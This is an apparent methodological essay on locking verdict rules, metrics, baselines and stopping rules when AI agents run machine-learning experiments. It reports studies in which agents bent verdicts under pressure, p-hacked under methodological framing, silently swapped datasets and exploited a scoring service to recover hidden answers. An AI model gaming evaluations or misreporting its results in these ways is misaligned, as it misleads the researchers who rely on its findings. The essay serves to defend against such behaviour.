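| 2.5 | 1 to 4 | Yes | Not supported: a real effect, but too small |
| 1 | −2 to 4 | No | Not supported: the data rule out five points |
| 4 | −4 to 12 | No | Inconclusive |
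| 8 | 3 to 13 | Yes | Inconclusive: some effect, but perhaps too small |

An agent that reported only whether results were statistically significant would put the third and fourth results in the same category, although one should end the project and the other should lead to more training runs. After the experiment, a team will be most tempted to call the last result a success.

The team can also use the rule to check whether the planned experiment can reach a verdict. Suppose they expect a true reduction of ten points, and repeated runs of the same training differ with a standard deviation of four points. With three runs per method, the interval extends at least 5.4 points either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of ten would be inconclusive. For an 80% chance of passing the five-point test, the standard error has to be about two points, which takes roughly eight runs per method.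 An agent can do this calculation quickly once someone has chosen the five-point threshold.

Without a rule, language models do not reliably distinguish a null result from an inconclusive one. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of invented results and varied how the prompt asked for an interpretation. One summary described a study large enough to rule out a sizeable effect, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.004 on its main measure. Another described a study with a fifth of the data and an interval from −0.171 to 0.024. Neither result was significant. Under an equivalence test with a limit of 0.05, the first would be a null result and the second would be inconclusive.

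Under a neutral prompt, 1 of 30 reports on the small study misstated its result. When the prompt asked for the strongest case that the findings were meaningful, all 30 did. Most of these reports correctly declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample, but then called the result a credible null. A prompt demanding harsh criticism produced errors in 70% of reports on the small study, and led the model to cast doubt on a real effect in 29 of 30 reports. Another language model judged the reports, and "no evidence of an effect" can be hard to distinguish from "evidence of no effect" in prose. Still, a few doubtful judgements can't explain the difference between 1 and 30.

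Giving an agent advice about statistics may work less well than giving it a rule. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude tended to treat results on either side of the 0.05 threshold as different in kind. Adding principles from the American Statistical Association to the prompt did not help. Newer models may do better than those tested, but the team can avoid the problem by giving the agent the limits and the wording for each verdict.

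### Agents that chose their own verdict rule

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on verdict rules. It uses data from an earlier project in which 73 human teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the hypothesis was supported, and the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

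Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent worked alone and completed 20 runs per condition, with no memory of earlier runs. In each run, it first wrote a plan of up to 750 words without analysing the data, then analysed the data and chose one of three conclusions: support, lack of support or not testable. It could not choose "inconclusive". The instructions listed eleven things the plan had to cover, from the choice of countries to the sensitivity analyses, but a rule for the verdict was not one of them.

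The agent received a neutral prompt in the default condition. In a second condition, the prompt said that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the third, the prompt instructed the agent to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, told to seek support | Codex, default | Codex, told to seek support |
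|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs concluding "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Average share of estimates significantly in favour | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Plans with an explicit verdict rule | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code's verdicts reversed, but its estimates barely changed. Anyone who checked only the estimates would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

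Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to plans that lacked a rule for the verdict. By their count, 11 of Claude Code's 20 default plans contained one (12 in another passage of the paper), such as declaring support if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Under the instruction to seek support, 12 plans had no rule, and at least 10 of those runs concluded "support". Without the instruction, only 2 of the 9 runs that lacked a rule reached that conclusion. The agent openly loosened its criteria in only three runs. In one, it declared support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the predicted direction, a criterion it introduced afterwards. The estimates came from overlapping data, so they were not 18 separate pieces of evidence. In another run, it relied on a result with a p-value of 0.10.

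However, the paper's counts suggest that missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Under the instruction to find support, only three more plans lacked a rule, but sixteen more runs ended in a verdict of "support". In the default condition, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in that verdict. Under the instruction, at least six of the eight runs with a rule did, because the 12 runs without one can account for at most 12 of the 18 supportive verdicts. So a rule offered little protection when the agent had written it after reading the instruction. Some of these rules may have been lenient, and the agent may have ignored others. Only two of the 20 conclusions under the instruction quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten in the default condition.

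None of Codex's default plans stated a rule for the verdict, yet its verdicts hardly changed under pressure. So a missing rule doesn't always lead to a biased verdict, but it leaves the verdict to the agent's habits, which the team may not know and which can change with the next model. When Codex did write criteria, it often counted a negative effect on either of two measures of immigration as support, which gives a false hypothesis two chances to pass.

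The experiment covers one dataset, two agents and one wording of the instruction. That wording was close to an order to cherry-pick, so a supportive verdict was partly obedience. The practical lesson for the sycophancy team is to write the rule for the verdict themselves, before the agent gets any hint of the result the team hopes for, and to have a separate script apply the rule to the numbers.

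The instruction that only stated a belief had much less effect. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, differences that chance could easily produce. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, opposite beliefs did lead agents to report different results. But those agents fitted many models before choosing one to report, while the agents in the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues had to plan before running anything. Planning first may have limited the effect of the stated belief. The experiments also differ in other ways. For example, Miao and colleagues compared opposite beliefs with each other, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared a single belief with a neutral prompt.

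### Requests that agents refuse, and requests they accept

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested whether AI agents would refuse to p-hack in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, a Stanford working paper from February 2026. In 640 sessions, Claude Code and Codex analysed the data of four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. The eight prompts combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure for a significant result.

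According to Balani and Panda, both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and when asked directly for significant results, which they refused to produce, saying this would be scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented searching through alternative analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents searched systematically and produced inflated estimates.

The inflation was larger where the research design left the analyst more freedom. A randomised experiment leaves relatively little, because the main analysis can compare the randomly assigned groups directly. In an observational study, the analyst has to choose which other differences between the groups to adjust for, and each defensible set of adjustments gives a different estimate. The sycophancy experiment is closer to a randomised experiment, provided the team fixes the estimand. If the agent can still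 choose how to handle refusals or which conversations count, it has much of the freedom that an analyst has in an observational study.

The prompt that worked is worrying because a careful researcher might write a similar one. Asking for a range of plausible estimates is good practice, and becomes p-hacking only when someone reports the favourable end of the range as the result. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a similar risk when agents repeat published analyses. A researcher acting in good faith may ask the agent to try other defensible approaches and keep the one closest to the expected result, which turns a robustness check into a search for agreement.

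Asher and colleagues found inflated estimates, while Alizadeh and colleagues found that the verdicts changed but the estimates did not. This may be partly because the second team counted every estimate an agent produced, and selecting a few favourable ones hardly changes the overall distribution. In both experiments, the agents refused a blunt request for selection but accepted one that sounded like good methodology, so their refusal is weak protection. A fixed verdict rule helps even when the agent doesn't recognise the request as misconduct.

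### Checking for unsupported conclusions afterwards

A team can measure how readily the agent says yes instead of committing to an analysis. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had Codex answer yes-or-no questions about 11 real datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each dataset, with small changes that should not affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a sentence stating a belief. They ran it another 100 times on copies with every column shuffled separately, which destroyed any real relationship. A "yes" is trustworthy only if the average answer on the real data is clearly above 50 and the answers differ from those on the shuffled data.

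Five datasets passed both checks. For another five, the average answer on the real data was a "no", so a "yes" from any single run would have been misleading. The remaining dataset, on schools, had an average answer of 55.8, but its answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data. The agent sometimes read too much into non-significant estimates or relied on the most favourable test. Its stated confidence poorly indicated how stable its conclusions were.

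These checks suit exploratory work, where nobody could have written a sensible rule in advance, and they can reveal a bias that no plan would mention. But they don't replace the verdict rule. Rewolinski and colleagues had to choose how much overlap to tolerate, and a team that picks this limit after seeing the answers can still influence the verdict. Repetition also takes little compute only when the agent is analysing existing data. In the sycophancy experiment, every repetition of the full procedure would mean training more models.

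### Severity

The statistical case for fixing the verdict rule early rests on the concept of a severe test, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo develops in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have gone against it had it been false. For example, the first result in the table of verdicts is an estimated reduction of nine points, with an interval from 6 to 12. If the true reduction were only five points, an experiment of that precision would give an estimate below nine about 98.6% of the time, so the claim that the method achieves more than five points has passed a severe test. The test is much weaker for the claim that the method achieves more than eight points, because the estimate would be below nine only 71% of the time if the true reduction were eight.

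These percentages hold only if the agent would have reported the same measure whatever the data. Suppose it had 20 independent measures, each with a true reduction of exactly five points, and reported the largest estimate. That estimate would reach nine points about 25% of the time, so the same nine points would be much weaker evidence. Claude Code's verdicts were an extreme case when it was instructed to seek support. It concluded "support" in 90% of runs on data that rarely led it to that verdict without the instruction, so a supportive verdict from that procedure provides almost no information.

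Daniel Lakens applies Mayo's account to preregistration in *The value of preregistration for psychological science* (2019). He argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was, and that registration alone makes a study neither better nor worse. This claim is narrower than the common one that preregistered results deserve more trust. A researcher who never considered a second analysis runs an equally severe test without a registered plan, but nobody else can verify that. If a registered rule accepts any of 20 outcomes as support, readers can see from the plan that the test was weak.

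A locked specification goes further than a public record because it can also prevent the agent from switching measures, which makes the test itself more severe. But severity concerns the step from the data to the tested statement. It assumes the statement is worth testing, and the critics' objections start with that assumption.

### Whether fixing a poor prediction adds anything

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that what we can learn about a theory from a statistical test depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory. If the prediction doesn't follow from the theory, a preregistered test of it reveals little about the theory, whatever its p-value. If it does follow from a strong theory, they argue, the theory already limits what researchers can claim, and registration is unnecessary. They see little reason to expect that registering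 studies will lead researchers to better theories, and worry that rewarding the practice will distract from developing them.

The specification for the sycophancy experiment has this flaw. Suppose the new method makes models never change an answer, right or wrong. Such a model would abandon far fewer correct answers, and its capability score might not change, because the general test contains no disputes. The locked rule would then return "supported", with valid error rates, even though the model now keeps its wrong answers when users correct it. Fixing the prediction earlier or making it harder to alter would not have prevented this.

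One reply is that preregistration was only meant to keep the statistics valid, not to improve theories. This is a good reply when people care only about the measured effect. Doctors can use a drug that reliably prevents strokes without a full theory of how it works, and a company may care only whether its model abandons fewer correct answers. The reply is weaker when someone draws a broader conclusion, as the team would by announcing that its method reduces sycophancy.

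Defenders can also reply that writing a plan forces people to think through their predictions. The larger samples in preregistered psychology studies do suggest better planning, but a well-planned study can still test a poor theory. The argument is also much weaker when an agent writes the plan, because the team that receives it hasn't done that thinking. Claude Code's plans included many elaborate checks that no human team had planned, yet nearly half of its plans, and all of Codex's, failed to state what would count as support.

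A better reply is that a written prediction gives reviewers something to criticise before the experiment. A reviewer who asks what else could produce the predicted result might think of the stubborn model within minutes. The team could then add a prediction that the new method will not reduce the rate of corrections by more than two points when the user is right and the model is wrong. As with registered reports, this helps only if someone reviews the plan.

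The other half of the objection, that a strong theory makes registration unnecessary, applies poorly to research by agents. Alizadeh and colleagues gave their agents the hypothesis in writing, and neither agent needed to change it to reach a different verdict. A precise theory of sycophancy might predict that abandoned answers will fall by ten points and corrections will stay constant, but it would not determine whether to count refusals or what to conclude from an interval of 3 to 13.

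## Fixing the metric, the data and the baselines

The verdict rule in the sycophancy experiment checks the reduction in abandoned answers and the loss of capability, each against its limit. An agent can change either number without changing the rule, for example by testing on easier conversations or by putting less effort into the usual training than into the new method. The specification therefore has to fix how the agent produces each number.

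### What two AI scientist systems chose

Luo and colleagues tested what two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, do when the brief leaves such choices open. To keep the systems from relying on memorised results, they invented the task of predicting whether a row of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule, such as containing an even number of squares.

In one test, Luo and colleagues examined the choice of benchmark, the dataset used to measure a method's performance. They prepared 20 datasets of rising difficulty, gave them random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. Each dataset came with an invented best published score, which was higher for the easier datasets. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four datasets on the list. A random draw would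 do that about once in 4,845 runs. The rate was nearly the same (79.6%) without the published scores. The AI Scientist v2 favored the easiest datasets when it could see the scores, drawing 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't see them. An even spread would have put 20% in each tier.

To check for cheating with the test data, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A model that had learned the true rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory did that. But in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used a small sample of the data or made up a new dataset, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory took similar shortcuts in two runs, in one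 case to make prototyping faster. Its papers did not mention the substitution, and neither did some of The AI Scientist v2's.

The test of metrics used two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues placed the wrong labels so that one measure came out lower than the other, which meant a system could make its results look better by reporting only the higher one. They found no evidence that either system did this deliberately. Agent Laboratory's choice mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the measures. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it was the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape measure, the higher one in those runs, but three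 runs are too few to show a preference. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as the training loss.

The last test checked whether the two systems' automatic judges use test scores to choose which attempt to report. Test scores used this way no longer fairly measure how good the chosen attempt is. Luo and colleagues collected sets of five attempts that ranked the same on the training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores. A judge that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same attempt. Agent Laboratory's judge chose the attempt with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and its judge chose the worst attempt 49.0% of the time, which it had never done before the reversal.

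These are only two systems, running on models from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may choose datasets more sensibly. But a better model would not necessarily fix the last problem, because the designers had let the judge see the test scores. In most of these cases, the systems seem to have done whatever was convenient, such as following the order of a list. A specification that names the dataset and the metric leaves less room for that.

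### Recording the whole configuration

Experiments on language models have many settings besides the dataset and the metric. Vaccaro built the 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment by combining nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different families that all show human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check.

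The simulation probably overstates the range a careful study would face, because each version used a single question and a real study would average over several. Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration. Still, a paper might mention most of the other choices in half a sentence, if at all.

Vaccaro's template, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, lists these settings as fields to complete before data collection. Researchers give the exact version of each model, and the date of access if they use it on a company's servers, because the company may change the model without changing its name. They record the settings that control randomness, the limits on length and retries, and the full text of every prompt. If a language model scores the answers, they also commit to its version and prompt. They state how they will handle refusals and malformed replies. For a robustness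 check, they list all the variants beforehand and report every one. Vaccaro wrote the template for studies of how models behave, so a team that trains models has to add the training data, the training settings and the baselines.

Defining a single metric can take a page of rules. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes rules for measuring how well a small language model predicts unseen text. They name the data files, forbid any change to their content or order, and require a measurement every 125 training steps and at the end. They also list violations, such as scoring fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads) while dividing by the full number, or printing a figure that the measuring procedure did not produce. The list is explicitly incomplete, and whoever applies it has to judge what the code does rather than how it looks.

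The sycophancy metric can mislead in a similar way if its denominator differs between models. Suppose the team asks each model 1,000 questions and disputes only the answers it gets right. The model with the usual training gets 800 right and abandons 240 of them (30%). The new method has damaged the other model's knowledge, so that model gets only the 600 easiest right and abandons 150 (25%). The apparent five-point improvement could come entirely from the 200 harder questions. If the first model abandoned 90 of those answers, it also abandoned 150 of the 600 easy ones, and the two models are equally sycophantic on the questions they both got right. The team can avoid this problem by writing the correct answer into each conversation in advance, so that every model has to defend the same 1,000 answers, though a model may defend a scripted answer less firmly than one of its own.

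The scoring model can also create a difference between methods. Suppose two models each abandon 20% of their answers, and the scoring model wrongly counts 5% of the kept answers as abandoned. It catches 90% of the first model's abandoned answers, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%. The new method makes the second model's wording vaguer, so the scoring model catches only 70% of its abandoned answers, and the measured rate is 18%. The four-point reduction comes entirely from the scoring. Checking the scoring model's average accuracy would not reveal this, so people have to check its accuracy separately for each method.

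With these problems in mind, the team might complete the specification like this:

| Field | Entry for the sycophancy experiment |
|---|---|
| Base model | One open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, identified by the hash of its file (a short code that changes if the file changes) |
| Training runs | Eight per method, with the random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, listed in advance |
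| Data | Version 1 of the conversation set: 300 conversations for development, which the agent can read, and 1,000 for the test, which it can't; no question appears in both |
| Conversations | A factual question, a scripted correct answer and a scripted objection from the user |
| Prompt and settings | One system prompt, given in full; the model always picks its most likely next token; replies of at most 300 tokens |
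| Sycophancy metric | 100 × (abandoned answers + refusals + unreadable replies) ÷ 1,000, averaged over the eight runs |
| Scoring model | A named version with a fixed prompt; people also label 500 replies per method, and the verdict is "inconclusive" if the scoring model's error in the rate differs between methods by more than three points |
| Capability metric | Percentage of correct answers on a named version of a general test, which a script compares with the answer key |
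| Exclusions | None; the agent repeats a run after a hardware failure, with the same seed, and tests the last saved model if training becomes unstable |
| Main baseline | The usual training, for the same computing time |
| Second baseline | The usual training plus a one-sentence instruction not to give up correct answers; reported, but not part of the verdict |
| Tuning budget | 20 trials for each trained method, judged on the development conversations; every version of the new method counts as a trial |

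An agent could draft all of this. People should check the scripted answers, the treatment of refusals and the list of baselines most carefully, because those entries can reverse the conclusion and depend on what the team wants to know.

### Giving the baselines a fair chance

The experiment's result is the difference between two methods, so a neglected baseline improves it as much as a better method would. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, describe how this happened with their own program, Orcetra, which tries many prediction models on a dataset and keeps the best. They compared it with two established programs, AutoGluon and FLAML, on 513 datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

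Most of that lead came from how they ran the comparison. Orcetra scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best score, while its competitors chose a model on the training data and used the test data once. Orcetra also checked the time limit only before starting a candidate. It used a median of 120 seconds per dataset, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. Zhang and Zhao then repeated part of the comparison with separate data for choosing models, a time limit enforced from outside and equal shares of the computer. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about what each of three equally good programs would get, and Orcetra no longer differed significantly from either competitor.

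Choosing on the test data accounted for only 4.8 of those 25 points, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. In theory, if K candidates have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the best-looking one can overstate its true performance by up to about σ√(2 ln K). The inflation that Zhang and Zhao measured reached 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about a fifth of that bound, because all the candidates were tested on the same items and much of the noise cancelled out. These results come from one program that tried a few dozen candidates, so the proportions could differ for an agent that makes hundreds of attempts. Still, a team that protects its test data but ignores computing time may miss the larger problem.

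Tuning effort matters in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats tuning as part of the method. If one method gets a long search for good settings and another runs with its defaults, the comparison partly measures the search. The methods don't need identical settings, but each needs a comparable opportunity to do well. The textbook also advises matching the baselines to the claim. A training method designed for safety is expected to beat one that ignores safety, so the informative comparison is with other safe methods. The sycophancy specification therefore includes a one-sentence instruction as a second baseline, since few people will need the new training if the instruction works as well.

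Comparable tuning can mean an equal number of trials or equal computing time, and the two can favour different methods. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026), which compares methods for making predictions from linked tables, gives 30 trials to a method that needs little computing time, and 10 and 4 to two that need a lot. Readers may disagree with this allocation, but the paper reports it. For all but one of the specialised methods the paper compares, earlier work had either done no tuning or not disclosed any.

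An agent is likely to make this imbalance worse, because the brief is about the new method. It might train 40 versions of the new method over three days and then run the usual training once, with default settings. Equal budgets aren't perfectly fair either, since an established method may come with settings that other people have refined for years. The team can still agree on a few rules before the agent starts:

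- Name every baseline, including the strongest ordinary method and the cheapest plausible alternative.
- Give each trained method the same budget, and count every version of the new method against it.
- Enforce the budget from outside the agent's code and record what each method actually used.
- Choose settings on development data, then test the chosen version of each method once.
- Run the baselines again on the same machines instead of copying old scores.

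Zhang and Zhao learned the last of these by accident. Their results folder held both the original run and a later one, and nothing showed which replaced the other. Merging the two runs raised Orcetra's win rate to 61.2%, mostly because its competitors had scored worse on a busier machine.

Under these rules, if the team can run 40 trials in total, the agent has only 20 for developing the new method and may miss a version that would have worked. That risk is reasonable when the question is whether the new method beats the usual one. It makes less sense early on, when the team only wants to know whether the idea can work at all.

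### A fixed evaluator and one editable file

A lock on the metric can be very simple. In *autoresearch*, a public code repository, Karpathy (2026) gives an agent a small program for training a language model and lets it look for improvements overnight. The repository has three main files. The first, which nobody changes during the work, prepares the data and contains the evaluator, the code that calculates the score. The second holds the model and the training procedure, and is the only file the agent edits. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes. The agent changes the second file, trains the model for five minutes, checks the score and keeps or discards the change. It repeats this about 12 times an hour.

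The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode unseen text, so lower is better. It is calculated by summing −log₂ p over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it, and dividing by the text's length in bytes. The more usual score, an average per token, depends on how the model's vocabulary divides the text. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average per token looks worse even if it predicts the text equally well. Dividing by bytes removes this effect, so the agent can change more of the model and the scores remain comparable.

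Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, let an agent run this loop for two days. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements cut training time on a somewhat larger model by 11%. The agent had not used the larger model to choose its changes, so the gains can't all have come from chance fluctuations in the score.

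The fixed parts also determine what counts as an improvement. With a five-minute limit, the agent will favour changes that help within five minutes on that particular computer, and a change that helps only after a week of training will look useless. For the same reason, Karpathy points out, results from different computers are not comparable. The setup has no hypothesis or verdict rule, and its only baseline is the best version so far, so it suits exploratory work. The repository locks the evaluator only by marking it as a file not to modify, and nothing would stop an agent that ignored this.

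*Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) adapts the design to transmission power in mobile networks and makes it stricter. The system checks the evaluator's hash at every step. Before each experiment, the agent must state one hypothesis and the observation that would disprove it. The system accepts a change only if it improves the score by more than the chance variation measured in repeated identical runs. At the end, the system scores the winning version once on separate data, because the agent's keep-or-discard decisions have tuned it to the original test set. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes another system that measures every score outside the code its agents can edit, so the agents can't simply print a better number.

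### Raising the score without solving the problem

A protected evaluator ensures that the score is calculated with the specified formula, but the agent may still find ways to raise it that are unrelated to what the team wanted to measure. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) provides the clearest example. The team gave nine agents, each running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

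The metric, performance gap recovered, is (s − w)/(c − w), where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with only the weak teacher. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000. The team fixed the metric but let the agents choose their own workflow, because prescribed steps had held them back. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far more than the roughly 112 hours two people would work in seven eight-hour days. More tuning of the published methods probably wouldn't have made up the difference,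 but nobody tested that.

To protect the score, Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' working environments, kept them behind a remote scoring service and balanced the data to eliminate known shortcuts, but the agents found others. Some used regularities in the data that happened to correlate with the right answers, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. Some repeated their training with different random seeds and built on the luckiest result. Others used feedback from the scoring service to work out hidden answers, or obtained answers in ways that bypassed both models. The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

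The agents in the main experiment could submit as often as they liked, which made the problem worse. But a cap on submissions suppressed the exploits only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

A team can also restrict what each submission reveals. In one setup in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the agent learns only whether its submission improved on the previous best, and the final test data never enter its working environment. This should make it harder for the agent to work out individual answers. It would probably do less to stop the agent from exploiting regularities in the data, which doesn't require knowing any particular answer. New test questions of the same kind don't reliably expose such shortcuts.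 Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts in the maths and coding data also worked on the test questions they had chosen to differ from the training data.

The same could happen in the sycophancy experiment. If all the scripted objections have a similar style, the new method might teach the model to resist only that style. The metric would still be exactly as the team wrote it, and the verdict would still be "supported".

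For this reason Wen and colleagues recommend trying the agents' methods on entirely different datasets. They applied two methods that the agents had developed on the chat task to maths and coding, allowing only the settings to change. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human-tuned baseline's score. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but made the model worse at coding, because it depended on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

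The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat task, well short of the best. They suspect the problem was the crude way they extracted the model's preferences. They tested only this method, so the trial provides little evidence about the others, but a method that scored 0.78 on the fixed metric gave no measurable gain in production.

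## Fixing when the experiment stops

The specification for the sycophancy experiment sets eight training runs per method. If the agent can see the scores as they arrive, it might stop after five runs because the gap looks good, or go on to twelve because it doesn't. Statisticians call this optional stopping. It can produce a false result even if the agent doesn't change the metric, the data or the verdict rule.

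### Stopping at a good moment

The measured gap between two methods fluctuates as more runs come in. An agent that checks the gap repeatedly and stops at the first significant result has several chances to mistake a random fluctuation for a real difference, and it never collects the later runs that might have reversed the result.

Suppose the team could afford 40 runs per method, and the agent tested for a difference after every eight, which makes five equally spaced looks. Let Z*(i) be the standardised gap in the i-th group of runs alone. If the methods don't differ, it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test after k groups uses all the data so far:

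Z(k) = (Z*(1) + … + Z*(k)) / √k

At each look, the agent declares a difference if Z(k) lies above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual limits for a 5% test. Five independent tests would give a 23% chance of a false positive, but these looks share data, and the correlation between look j and a later look k is √(j/k). DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, explain how to calculate the chance of first crossing a limit at each look by numerical integration. With a limit of 1.96 every time, the results are:

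| Looks so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false positive by then | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 12.6% | 14.2% |

The statistician Klim McPherson published similar calculations in 1974. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, ten looks at the data raise the false-positive rate to nearly 20%. With no limit on the number of looks, the rate approaches 100%, so an agent with enough computing time can eventually get a significant result for any method.

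The team's own verdict rule has the same weakness. Under this rule, a method whose true reduction is exactly five points has a 5% chance of passing the sycophancy test. If the agent applied the rule five times as data came in and stopped at the first pass, the chance would be about 13%.

### The best of many seeds

An agent can also finish all its runs and report the best one. Training the same model twice with different random seeds gives different scores, so the best of many runs looks better than the method really is. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of K runs exceeds the mean on average by σ times

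κ(K) = K ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(K−1) dz,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. This is 1.03 for 4 runs, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20.

In the sycophancy example, σ is four points, so the best of 20 runs of an unchanged method would look about 7.5 points less sycophantic than the method's average, which is more than the five-point reduction the team requires. Comparing the best run of each method doesn't reliably solve the problem. If scores had a standard deviation of six points under the new method and four under the usual training, the new method's best of 20 runs would look 3.7 points better even if the two averages were equal. Comparing averages over all 20 runs avoids this bias.

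Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured a related effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. A version can score better by luck, mainly because the set of test questions is small. In a preregistered study, the final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions to choose between versions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six points.

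Some research agents now check for luck before they accept an improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that measures σ, the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of the same program. The team accepts a gain of more than 2σ at once and reruns a smaller gain with a second seed. If the current best score also comes from a single run, the difference between two equally good programs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so about 8% of useless changes would pass without a second run, which adds up to many false improvements over hundreds of changes. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) also reruns the agent's best result with new seeds at the end, and credits it only if it clearly exceeds the measured noise.

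### Planned looks

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, list the seeds, and test once at the end. This needs no special statistics, but it wastes resources when the answer is obvious halfway through. In medicine the problem is more serious, because patients may continue to receive the worse treatment. Clinical researchers therefore developed group-sequential designs, which allow several tests as data accumulate and use stricter significance thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

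Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a limit that starts very high and falls with each look. For five looks, it is 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k.

| Look | Runs per method | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit | p-value needed under O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 16 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 0.001 |
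| 3 | 24 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 32 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 40 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

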